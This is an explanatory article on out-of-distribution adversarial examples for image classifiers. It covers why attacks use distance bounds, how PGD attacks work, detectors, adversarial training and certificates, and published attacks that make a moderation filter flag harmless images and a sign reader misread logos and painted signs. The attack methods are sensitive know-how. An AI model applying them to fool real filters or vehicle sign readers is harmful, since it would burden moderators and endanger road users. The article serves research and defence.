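# Why out-of-distribution adversarial examples are made under distance bounds, and how near successful attacks lie to their starting points

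## What is an out-of-distribution adversarial example?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) adversarial example is an input that shows nothing a classifier has learned to recognise, and that an attacker has altered until the classifier assigns it to a class the attacker chose. The original input may be a company logo, an unrelated photograph or random noise. For example, a traffic-sign classifier may label a slightly altered logo as a stop sign with near-total confidence.

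The idea of an out-of-distribution adversarial example grew out of research on ordinary adversarial examples, which start from inputs the classifier should get right. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes images whose class an attacker can switch at will, often with a change so small that people still see the original object. If the classifier labels an altered picture of a cat "truck", the label is wrong because the picture still shows a cat. A logo, by contrast, has no correct class among the classifier's options, so any label is wrong, whether or not the logo has been altered.

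### Classifiers, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. Much of the research uses the CIFAR-10 dataset. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Some papers write these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while others divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

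A neural network turns the 3,072 numbers into ten scores, called logits. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives ten probabilities that sum to 1. The class with the largest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that, because softmax uses the exponential, small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal. With two classes, a lead of 1 in the logits gives a confidence of 0.73, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98.

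An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, as the 10,000 test images do for a CIFAR-10 model. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution and shows none of the classes the model was trained to recognize. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, give the example of a handwritten digit from MNIST, another standard dataset. A CIFAR-10 model given a handwritten 7, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, will still classify it as an airplane, a truck or one of the other eight classes, because the model has no "none of these" class and its ten probabilities must sum to 1 for any image.

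Digits, photographs and logos are meaningful OOD inputs because a person can recognise what they show. Noise inputs consist of random pixels and have no recognisable content. Either kind can be an attack's starting point, meaning the input before the attacker alters it.

### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker may change any of the 3,072 values, and a norm summarizes the changes as one number. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the commonly used norms, two of which matter most for OOD attacks. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

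Suppose an image has only three values, each between 0 and 1. The original is (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and the altered version is (0.23, 0.46, 0.90), so the changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L∞ distance is 0.04, and the L2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

A distance bound, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make in a stated norm. For CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ bound is 8/255, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The public leaderboard that supplies the test models for *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for checking robustness, uses it. Papers that report L2 distances need a way across. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the relevant inequality: for an input with *d* values, the L2 distance is never smaller than the L∞ distance and never larger than √*d* times that distance. The upper limit applies when every value changes by the full amount allowed.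 For CIFAR-10 it comes to

$$\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255} \;\approx\; 55.43\times 0.0314 \;\approx\; 1.74.$$

An L∞ bound of 8/255 implies an L2 bound of 1.74, but the reverse does not hold. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values from 0 to 1, which gives an L2 distance of √3 ≈ 1.73 but an L∞ distance of 1, about 32 times the bound of 8/255. The figure of 1.74 is also generous, because the inputs within the L∞ bound form a cube in 3,072 dimensions and 1.74 is the distance from its centre to a corner. By an approximation in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, an L2 ball with the same volume as the cube has a radius only 0.48 times as long, or about 0.84.

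### The attack

The attacker picks a target class *T* and looks for an altered input x̃ near the starting point *x*. Sehwag and colleagues write the task as

$$\text{find } \tilde{x} \text{ such that } f(\tilde{x})=T \quad\text{and}\quad d(\tilde{x},x)<\varepsilon,$$

where *f* is the classifier and *d* the chosen distance. In this form the problem is hard to solve, because the answer *f* jumps from one class to another and gives no hint of which way to move. Attackers therefore minimise a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the classifier comes closer to answering *T*. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of *T*. It keeps falling after *T* has taken the lead, so an attack that goes on minimising it also drives the confidence towards 1.

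Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to do the minimising. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. In its targeted form, one step reads

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\!\left(x^{t}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\,\ell(x^{t},T)\right)\right),$$

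where ℓ is the loss, α the step size and Π the projection, an operation that returns the result to the nearest point inside the bound.

Suppose the bound is 8, the step size is 2, and one pixel value starts at 120 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for class *T*, and works backwards to find the gradient, which shows whether increasing each of the 3,072 values would raise or lower the loss. For this value the gradient is negative, so increasing it lowers the loss, and the attacker raises it by 2, to 122. Values with a positive gradient go down by 2. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The projection then limits each value to within 8 of its starting point, here 112 to 128, so 122 stays unchanged. If the gradient stays negative, the value reaches 128 on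 the fourth step. The fifth step would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 255 so that the result remains an image.

Sehwag and colleagues ran between 100 and 1,000 steps per attack and found that OOD attacks usually converged within 100. They mostly gave the attacker complete knowledge of the network (the white-box setting). For the target, they picked either a random class other than the one the model already predicted, or the least-likely class, which had the lowest probability at the starting point. Their main measure was the target success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class.

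A failed PGD attack is evidence, but not proof, that no successful alteration lies within the bound. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated, much better solutions that PGD does not find.

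### Detectors, adversarial training and certificates

An OOD detector is meant to reject unfamiliar inputs before anyone uses the classifier's answer. As defined in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), it computes a score for each input and accepts only those that reach a threshold. The simplest score, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the classifier's own confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still rated it a baseline that is hard for newer methods to beat. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) reports that the confidence score has a miss rate of about 24% on unaltered digits shown to CIFAR-10 models, averaged over three copies of the network.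 Detectors that use this score are vulnerable to attack, because an attacker who pushes the probability of *T* towards 1 also raises the score.

Adversarial training works on the classifier itself. At each stage of training, an attack alters the training images, and the network learns to give the altered versions their original labels. Mądry and colleagues express this as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

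The inner part searches for the change δ, within the allowed set *S*, that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to keep that damage small. The formula includes the correct label *y*, so in this form the method cannot use an input without one. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of attacked test images correctly, and the ten models in *Auto-ART* range from 43% to 71% at a bound of 8/255. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. One network design used by Sehwag and colleagues scored 95.1% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after normal training and 87.2% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with normally trained ones of the same architecture and still reports a substantial loss.

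A certificate is a proof that no change within a given distance of a given input can produce a stated failure, usually a change of class. One method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it stays the same within a certain L2 distance. The share of images that can be certified falls quickly as the distance grows. The best CIFAR-10 models in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gave a correct and certified answer for 81% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.25 and for 25% at a radius of 1.75, and the models tuned for the larger radius classified only about half of the unaltered images correctly. A certificate at 1.75 covers every change that an L∞ bound of 8/255 permits, because none of those changes exceeds an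 L2 distance of 1.74. Other certificates come from formal verification, which analyses the network's arithmetic directly. Vassilev and colleagues note that it scales poorly to large networks and requires a great deal of computing.

### From traffic signs to a formal definition

Researchers knew before 2018 that a classifier could confidently label images with no recognisable object. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes earlier work in which evolutionary search, a process of random variation and selection, produced images that people could not recognise but that a network classified with high confidence. Later architectures still have this problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a blank canvas and changed at most 2% of its pixels. As the changes accumulated, the confidence of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, rose steadily for a chosen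 class.

Traffic signs turned this curiosity into an attack with a starting point that somebody might care about. In January 2018 Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, described what they called a Sign Embedding attack, which alters logos and other harmless signs so that a car's sign reader takes them for traffic signs. A month later the same group gave it the name that stuck. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, contrasted an Out-of-Distribution attack, which may begin anywhere in the space of images, with the earlier In-Distribution attacks, which begin from training or test data. Their reasoning was that a car passes countless objects that are not traffic signs, and that its classifier returns an answer for every one it is shown. Distance entered their basic formula as a penalty:

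$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(\tilde{x},x)+\lambda\,\ell(\tilde{x},T).$$

The attacker trades a smaller change against a surer result, and λ sets the rate of exchange. No fixed limit on the change appears.

Sehwag and colleagues gave the general definition in 2019. An attacker takes a starting point from a distribution that differs from the training distribution and shares none of its labels, then adds a change δ intended to make the classifier output *T*, one of its training classes. The result is an OOD adversarial example. The attacker can use any existing attack method to find δ. The definition covers only targeted attacks, because in an untargeted attack the attacker seeks any class except the correct one, and an OOD input has no correct class to exclude. *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning* (Sehwag, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the work, appeared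 at a security workshop that November.

The definition includes no distance bound ε, so a logo repainted from edge to edge would satisfy it as well as one with an invisible change. Sehwag and colleagues added distance bounds separately, to represent content the attacker needs to keep and to measure how far successful attacks lie from their starting points. They used fixed bounds instead of a penalty on distance so that they could compare results across datasets, attacks and defences.

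### Why unaltered inputs serve an attacker poorly

Even if a classifier gives a wrong answer to every OOD input, an attacker still has two reasons to alter one, according to Sehwag and colleagues. Unaltered inputs usually get low confidence, which makes them easy for a detector to catch, and the attacker cannot choose the class. In their overview, ten unaltered OOD images were classified as truck four times, ship twice, and horse, frog, bird and airplane once each, with a mean confidence of 0.53. In the earlier traffic sign work by Sitawarin and colleagues, an unaltered logo was classified as "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, too low for the system to accept, while an altered version was classified as "Stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

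Sehwag and colleagues measured the difference on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. For each of its ten classes, they drew 1,000 images from an OOD collection and averaged the probability that the network gave to that class. They then attacked the images with PGD under an L∞ bound, targeting that class, and averaged the probability again. The table gives the lowest and highest of the ten class averages. ImageNet and VOC12 are collections of photographs.

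| Starting points | Unaltered | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.00 to 0.62 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| ImageNet | 0.01 to 0.29 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| VOC12 | 0.02 to 0.17 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Photographs from the internet | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 to 0.97 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

With unaltered digits, the average probability of the attacker's chosen class ranged from practically zero to 0.62, depending on the class. After the attack, the choice of class made little difference.

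The low figures in the middle column are better evidence that the attacker lacks control than that the network lacks confidence. A network could be completely certain about every photograph and still average only 0.10 for each class, if its answers were spread evenly over the ten classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured confidence in whichever class scored highest, and found a mean of 0.72 when a CIFAR-10 network was given photographs of scenes and 0.77 when it was given Gaussian noise. For a network trained on digits, confidence on noise was 0.91. These values are low only compared with the figure of about 0.98 that a good CIFAR-10 network reaches on its own test images, and detectors rely on that gap.

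Theory also gives reason to doubt that networks have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always highly confident about inputs far enough from their training data. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be from that data, and they found that extra training could lower confidence on distant images. But overconfidence on unaltered OOD inputs remains a research problem in its own right, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) is a recent attempt to address it.

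The case for altering the input looks weakest with Gaussian noise. One class averaged 0.97 on unaltered noise, so an attacker who wanted that class could submit raw noise and expect to succeed. An attacker who wanted any of the other nine classes would have to alter the input, because those classes together averaged about 0.03.

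## Why limit the change when the input has no correct label?

For an ordinary adversarial example, the distance bound takes the place of labeling the altered picture. A researcher who alters a thousand pictures of cats rarely has people to label each one again, so the researcher assumes that a small enough change leaves a cat a cat and that the answer "truck" must be a mistake. A logo belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so it seems an attacker could repaint all of it without making the classifier's answer any more wrong.

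### How a small bound protects a label

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) trace the usual definition of an adversarial example to this assumption about small changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had argued for the assumption from the way computers store pictures. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. The usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 is eight times as large. An 8-bit file can record changes of that size, so the assumption then rests on what people see in the picture.

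In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call the technique of giving an unlabelled point the label of a nearby labelled point label propagation. They add that it reaches only a small fraction of all possible inputs, and that nobody has a good automatic way to evaluate a classifier on the rest. These remaining inputs include logos, stray photographs and noise.

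Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, supply notation that makes the difference exact. They imagine an oracle 𝒪, in practice a group of people, that gives every input its true class or else the symbol ⊥, the "garbage class", for anything that shows none of the classes. For an in-distribution image *x* with label *y*, the assumption reads

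$$\mathcal{O}(x)=y \ \text{ and } \ \|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathcal{O}(\tilde{x})=y.$$

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input made so that the classifier's output differs from the oracle's label, *f*(x̃) ≠ 𝒪(x̃). The oracle assigns a logo no class, written 𝒪(*x*) = ⊥, and a ten-class network cannot output ⊥, so the inequality holds even when the logo is unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a classifier to match the oracle only on inputs to which the oracle assigns a class.

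The assumption can also fail for ordinary images if the bound is large. For each of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the closest digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide their changes. They counted a change as successful when more than 70% of the people they asked agreed on a new label. With an L∞ bound of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an automated version of the attack succeeded for 21% of the digits and changes made by hand succeeded for 26%. With a bound of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

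One network was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change up to that larger bound of 0.4. On the altered digits, it agreed with people in 60% of the automated cases and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the old label even for images that now showed a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that fixing this with a better distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could use it to build a perfect classifier by looking up the nearest labelled image.

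There is more room for error on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues found that noise makes most images unrecognisable at an L∞ distance of about 0.2, more than six times the usual bound. Some benchmarks are designed to check that people can still recognise the images. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) stops increasing an attack's strength once the images begin to confuse people, or earlier if an adversarially trained model's accuracy drops below 25%.

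### Keeping content and measuring distance

Sehwag and colleagues raise the question of why anyone should limit OOD attacks, and answer it with two separate reasons.

One reason is that the attacker may need to keep what the input shows. The attacker may have to start from a particular object, such as a sign that already hangs beside a road. Or the attacker may want a filter to reject a harmless picture, which must then stay harmless after the change. The next section describes real attacks of both kinds. This reason applies only to meaningful OOD inputs, because random pixels have no content to preserve.

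The other reason is to measure how far adversarial examples lie from their starting points. Earlier researchers had used distance bounds to do this for training and test images. They found adversarial examples very close to those images in undefended models, and robust training made examples within a given distance harder to find. Sehwag and colleagues wanted the same information about OOD starting points. This reason applies to noise as well as to logos and photographs. However, measuring distance doesn't show how much change an attacker would accept, and Sehwag and colleagues point out that an attacker who starts from noise can relax the bound and succeed more often. The success rate of bounded attacks on noise therefore likely understates what a real attacker could do with noise, even if it is a good measurement of distance.

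The two purposes call for different experiments. Write the smallest successful change for a starting point *x* and a target class *T* as

$$r_T(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)=T\},$$

where *x* + δ must remain a valid image. If the aim is to model an attacker who must keep a logo legible, the researcher first settles how much change the logo can bear, calls that ε, and reports how often *r* falls within it. If the aim is to measure distance, the researcher wants *r* itself, and so has to vary ε or search for the smallest change directly. Carlini and colleagues list both kinds of measure for ordinary attacks: the worst loss an attacker can cause within a fixed budget, and the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial example.

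Success rate and distance can lead to different conclusions about whether a defence has worked. Suppose an attacker is limited to a change of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a defence raises *r* from 2 to 7 for every logo. Successful attacks now lie three and a half times as far away, but the success rate stays at 100%, so the defence is useless against this attacker. If a second defence then raises *r* from 7 to 9, the success rate falls to zero, although the distance has increased by much less.

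The two uses also require different things of the norm. To stand for content, a norm has to track what people see, and the usual norms do this badly. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes it for a viewer, but is a large change in any of these norms for most images. When the norm is used to measure distance, the researcher only needs to apply the same one to every model.

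For a defended model, ε can be set to the bound its developers set out to resist. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for attacks on a defence, since success at a larger distance may be interesting but does not refute the developers' claims. Using the same bound for OOD inputs makes the attacks easy to compare with ordinary ones. But developers choose that bound with labelled images in mind, and it does not show how much of a logo an attacker needs to keep.

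### What attacks without a bound find

Evolutionary search sets no limit on how much an image can change. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed each candidate image to a trained network and kept, for each class, the image that the network had so far classified with the most confidence. They then randomly altered one of the kept images and repeated the process. Because they selected images only by the network's confidence, an image could drift any distance from where it began.

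The search took two forms. In the direct form, each pixel started at a random value and changed independently. In the indirect form, a small mathematical function computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favoured symmetry and repeated patterns. Against a network trained on MNIST, the direct search took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. These images looked like television static. The indirect search did equally well, and its images had more strokes and bars, but a person still wouldn't read any of them as a digit.

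The direct search worked less well on a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The indirect search reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues then averaged the confidence of three different network designs, so that an image had to fool them together, and the search still found images at 90% or more for 231 classes. They also followed the gradient from a nearly uniform image, the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise, and obtained mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99%.

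Goodfellow and colleagues thought that evolving the images took more effort than the task required. They called inputs that belong to none of the classes "rubbish class" examples and drew them at random. They used 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to test networks trained on MNIST and 1,000 to test a network trained on CIFAR-10, and counted an error whenever a network gave any class a probability above 0.5.

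| Classifier | Errors on noise | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout network | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, softmax regression (no hidden layers) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| MNIST, radial basis function network | 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout network is closely related to the ReLU networks described earlier. A radial basis function network, by contrast, responds only to inputs near certain fixed points, so it gives no confident answer to noise far from them. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the other networks' confident answers on their nearly linear parts, which fits Hein and colleagues' later result on ReLU networks. The MNIST noise was far from the training data. About two-thirds of values drawn from a standard Gaussian fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that their MNIST pixels occupy, so no camera or scanner could have produced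 these samples, and the first three rows probably overstate the danger from real image files.

Random noise gave no control over the class. In 49.7% of its errors, the CIFAR-10 network labeled the noise a frog, and it never chose airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore took one step along the gradient of the class they wanted, and drew fresh noise if that failed. A single try succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. Tries for frog and truck always succeeded, while tries for airplane, the hardest class, succeeded 24.7% of the time. An attacker who doesn't need a particular starting point can keep drawing new noise until a try succeeds.

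Researchers never settled on one name for such inputs. Nguyen and colleagues called them "fooling images", and *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) uses "distal adversarials" for noise-like images that a model classifies with high confidence.

### Why success without a bound cannot rank models

Near-total success does not show that the network under attack is weak if the distance bound is so loose that any network would fail. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ bound of 1 lets the attacker replace the starting point with any image, including a training photograph that the classifier correctly assigns to *T*. Every classifier that assigns any image to *T* must then fail, however good it is. Even a bound of 0.5 lets the attacker erase the starting point, because, as Carlini and colleagues observe, a change of that size can turn any image into the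 same solid grey.

Researchers therefore use unbounded attacks to test the attack rather than the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences that only appeared to work, treats anything short of 100% success at a sufficiently large bound as a sign that the attack needs improvement. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports this check for a defended network, whose accuracy under attack was 43.65% at a bound of 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255, and zero at both 64/255 and 255/255. A reader who saw only the last figure could not tell this network from one with no defence. The useful information is how quickly accuracy falls as the bound grows, which is why Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting distance rather than success rate for unbounded attacks.

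The evolved images show that a low success rate can also mislead. The direct and indirect searches attacked the same ImageNet network, so the wide gap between their median confidences must come from the searches. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with an extra class for fooling images, the indirect search reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. Confident, unrecognisable images may have become rarer, or this kind of search may have become worse at finding them, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives reason to suspect the search. They trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but one gradient step from the noise could still fool it.

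### When a large change makes the answer correct

Unlimited changes also make it unclear what counts as a successful attack. An attacker could paint a truck over a logo, and the classifier would then be right to answer "truck".

Carlini and colleagues remark that an unbounded attack on an ordinary image can always succeed by turning it into a real member of the other class. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, write that the altered images tend to show features of the class the model predicts when an attack on a robust model has a large enough L2 budget. They argue that such images are not adversarial, because their true class has changed or has at least become ambiguous.

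The extension to OOD inputs is an inference from the definitions. Sehwag and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier outputs the target class, *f*(x̃) = *T*. In the notation of Tramèr and colleagues, the starting point has no correct label, 𝒪(*x*) = ⊥, but an unbounded attack can change it into a real example of the target class, 𝒪(x̃) = *T*, and a correct classification is then counted as a successful attack. Even an ideal classifier, one that could answer "none of these" and always agreed with people, would be counted as failing once the bound was large enough to reach the nearest picture of a truck, if that were the target. No defence could push successful attacks further away than that picture without making the classifier wrong about trucks. Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ordinary MNIST attacks, where the median L2 distance from a digit to the most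 similar digit of another class is below 9, so no sound evaluation can report a greater median robustness.

Whether gradient attacks produce actual images of the target class depends on the classifier. With a normally trained classifier, they generally do not. Augustin and colleagues show a targeted attack on such a model that immediately reaches very high confidence while adding only fine-grained noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the changes produced using ordinary classifiers as imperceptible and meaningless. Goodfellow and colleagues printed their altered noise so that readers could confirm it contained no airplanes.

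Adversarially trained classifiers behave so differently that *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used them to generate pictures. Its method is the targeted PGD attack from the previous section with a large L2 bound.

For CIFAR-10 they trained the network to resist changes of up to 0.5, then generated images with ε = 30, sixty times as much. On a scale from 0 to 1, no CIFAR-10 image lies further than √3072 × 0.5 ≈ 27.7 from solid grey, so a change of 30 is enough to erase any starting image. For ImageNet they trained at 3 and generated at 40. These images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a distance of 40 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.10, or 26 steps out of 255. This is less drastic than for CIFAR-10 but still more than enough to change an image's subject. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple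 at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22.

The generated pictures look like members of their classes, but the numerical evidence is mixed. On ImageNet, they had an Inception Score of 259, a measure that rewards variety and confident classification by a separate network. BigGAN, the leading image generator of the time, scored 233.1, and real training images scored 331.9. But the method did worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree because the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. The network that computes the Inception Score may therefore classify them with more confidence than their quality warrants.

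They drew each starting point from a Gaussian distribution fitted to real images of the target class, so it already had roughly the right colours in roughly the right places. They also turned hand-drawn sketches into realistic animals, and steered photographs towards other classes with a budget of 300. Later experiments on defended models produced recognisable images from noise. Together, these results make it likely that large-budget OOD attacks on robust models sometimes produce real members of the target class.

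The evidence shows only that altered images sometimes contain features of the class the network assigns them. Augustin and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training still leaves a network highly confident about altered OOD images in which no feature of the class appears. Many results probably fall in between. Some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved contain hints of their class, such as orange against blue water for a starfish, or red stitching on white for a baseball. People who know the label can see why the network chose it, but they would not have named the object without it.

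A small bound largely removes this ambiguity, through a new form of the argument about labels. An OOD input has a correct answer, "none of these", even if the classifier cannot give it. If the change is small enough, that answer stays correct, and any confident classification of the altered input is still an error. Augustin and colleagues use the same idea when they train a network to spread its probability evenly over all classes throughout a small region around each OOD image.

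How small the bound must be to prevent the change from drawing a recognizable object depends on the starting point. An all-black image shows no digit, but raising the pixels along the outline of a 7 from 0 to 0.3 produces a dim but legible 7, and this stays within the L∞ bound of 0.3 that researchers commonly use for MNIST. At the CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, a shape drawn the same way would be at most very faint on a plain background, and it would be invisible in a busy photograph or noise.

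## What does the attacker need to preserve?

Sehwag and colleagues use two attacks, one on a content filter and one on a traffic-sign reader, to illustrate the attacker's need to preserve content. The attacker has to preserve very different things in the two cases, and a limit on pixel changes describes some of these needs poorly.

### Harmless pictures that a filter flags

Clarifai's content moderation model scores each image for five classes: safe, suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. Sehwag and colleagues could submit images and read the scores but had no access to the network's internals, so they estimated its gradients from the scores. They used 30 images that the model initially classified as safe: ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset and ten samples of Gaussian noise. The attack produced a version of every image for each of the other four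 classes, taking about 3,000 queries on average and reaching a mean confidence of 0.7 in the target class. In the published example, changing pixel values by at most 16 out of 255 moved an image from "safe" at 0.96 to "explicit" at 0.9.

The attack harms the moderators who check what the filter flags. If an attacker uploads thousands of such pictures from fake accounts, moderators must spend their time clearing safe images while real violations wait. Sehwag and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack. They also mention an accidental case, in which software used by London's Metropolitan Police to find nudity reportedly flagged desert scenes, which many people use as wallpaper.

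The pictures have to stay harmless because a flag on real gore would be correct. They don't have to keep showing the original digit, since a picture of a teapot would waste a moderator's time just as well. Staying close to a harmless picture is a convenient way to keep the final image harmless, but not the only way. The ten noise images had no content to preserve.

This case also differs from a logo shown to a sign reader because the filter has a class for harmless pictures. Each starting image therefore had a correct label, "safe", and the attack made the filter give a wrong one, much as an ordinary adversarial attack does.

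The desert scenes also suggest an attack that takes less effort. If a filter already flags some harmless photographs, an attacker can collect those and upload them unaltered. Gilmer and colleagues describe the equivalent for ordinary classifiers, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs and hopes for a mistake. Altering the pictures gives the attacker more control, but at 3,000 queries each, a thousand pictures would take three million. Sitawarin and colleagues wrote in *DARTS* that OOD attacks on content moderation might be of limited interest, but several of them ran the Clarifai test a year later.

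### Logos and custom signs

In 2018, Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a traffic sign recognition system that had two stages. A detector searched video frames for circular shapes, then a classifier trained on 43 kinds of German traffic sign labeled each shape, unless its confidence was too low. The classifier was 98.5% accurate on real signs.

The attacks use two kinds of OOD starting point. In the logo attack, the altered logo should still look like the original, so the method penalises large changes. In the custom sign attack, the attacker starts from a blank coloured disc and can paint it in any colours, with no penalty for large changes, but only inside a mask such as a star or the words "Hello, World!". The finished sign shows a patchily coloured shape or text that passers-by might take for graffiti.

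Both kinds of sign had to work from different angles and distances and in different light, so the attack optimised them over many simulated views. It also discouraged changes *below* a certain size, because very faint changes to a printed logo can disappear in printing and filming, and the attack may then fail.

In the digital test, Sitawarin and colleagues altered seven logos towards 20 target classes each. Of these 140 attacks, 85.71% succeeded on the image as produced, and the success rate was 65.07% when they varied the simulated viewing conditions. They also made 180 custom signs by combining three discs with six masks and aiming each pair at ten targets. These signs succeeded less often than the logos, and the researchers suggest that confining the change to a mask was the stricter limit.

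Sitawarin and colleagues then printed two signs of each kind as 30-inch posters, fixed them to a pole and drove past with a camera behind the windscreen. *Rogue Signs*, which first reported the results, found that the classifier gave the target class in 95.24% of frames for the custom signs and 56.60% for the logos. *DARTS*, which averages three runs, gives 96.51% and 52.50%. The 95.2% that Sehwag and colleagues quote for custom signs is the *Rogue Signs* figure.

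These percentages count only video frames in which the detector had found the sign. They come from two posters of each kind, which the researchers picked because they had done well in simulation. So 95.2% does not mean that 95 out of 100 custom signs would fool a car. The gap between custom signs and logos also does not show how much an attacker gains from painting freely, because logos did better in the digital test, and Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the logo they chose had a harder target class.

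They also attacked a classifier that they had adversarially trained on altered traffic signs, in the digital setting:

| Starting point | Success, normal training | Success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic signs | 54.34% | 2.53% |
| Logos | 85.71% | 11.42% |
| Custom signs | lower than for logos | 6.67% |

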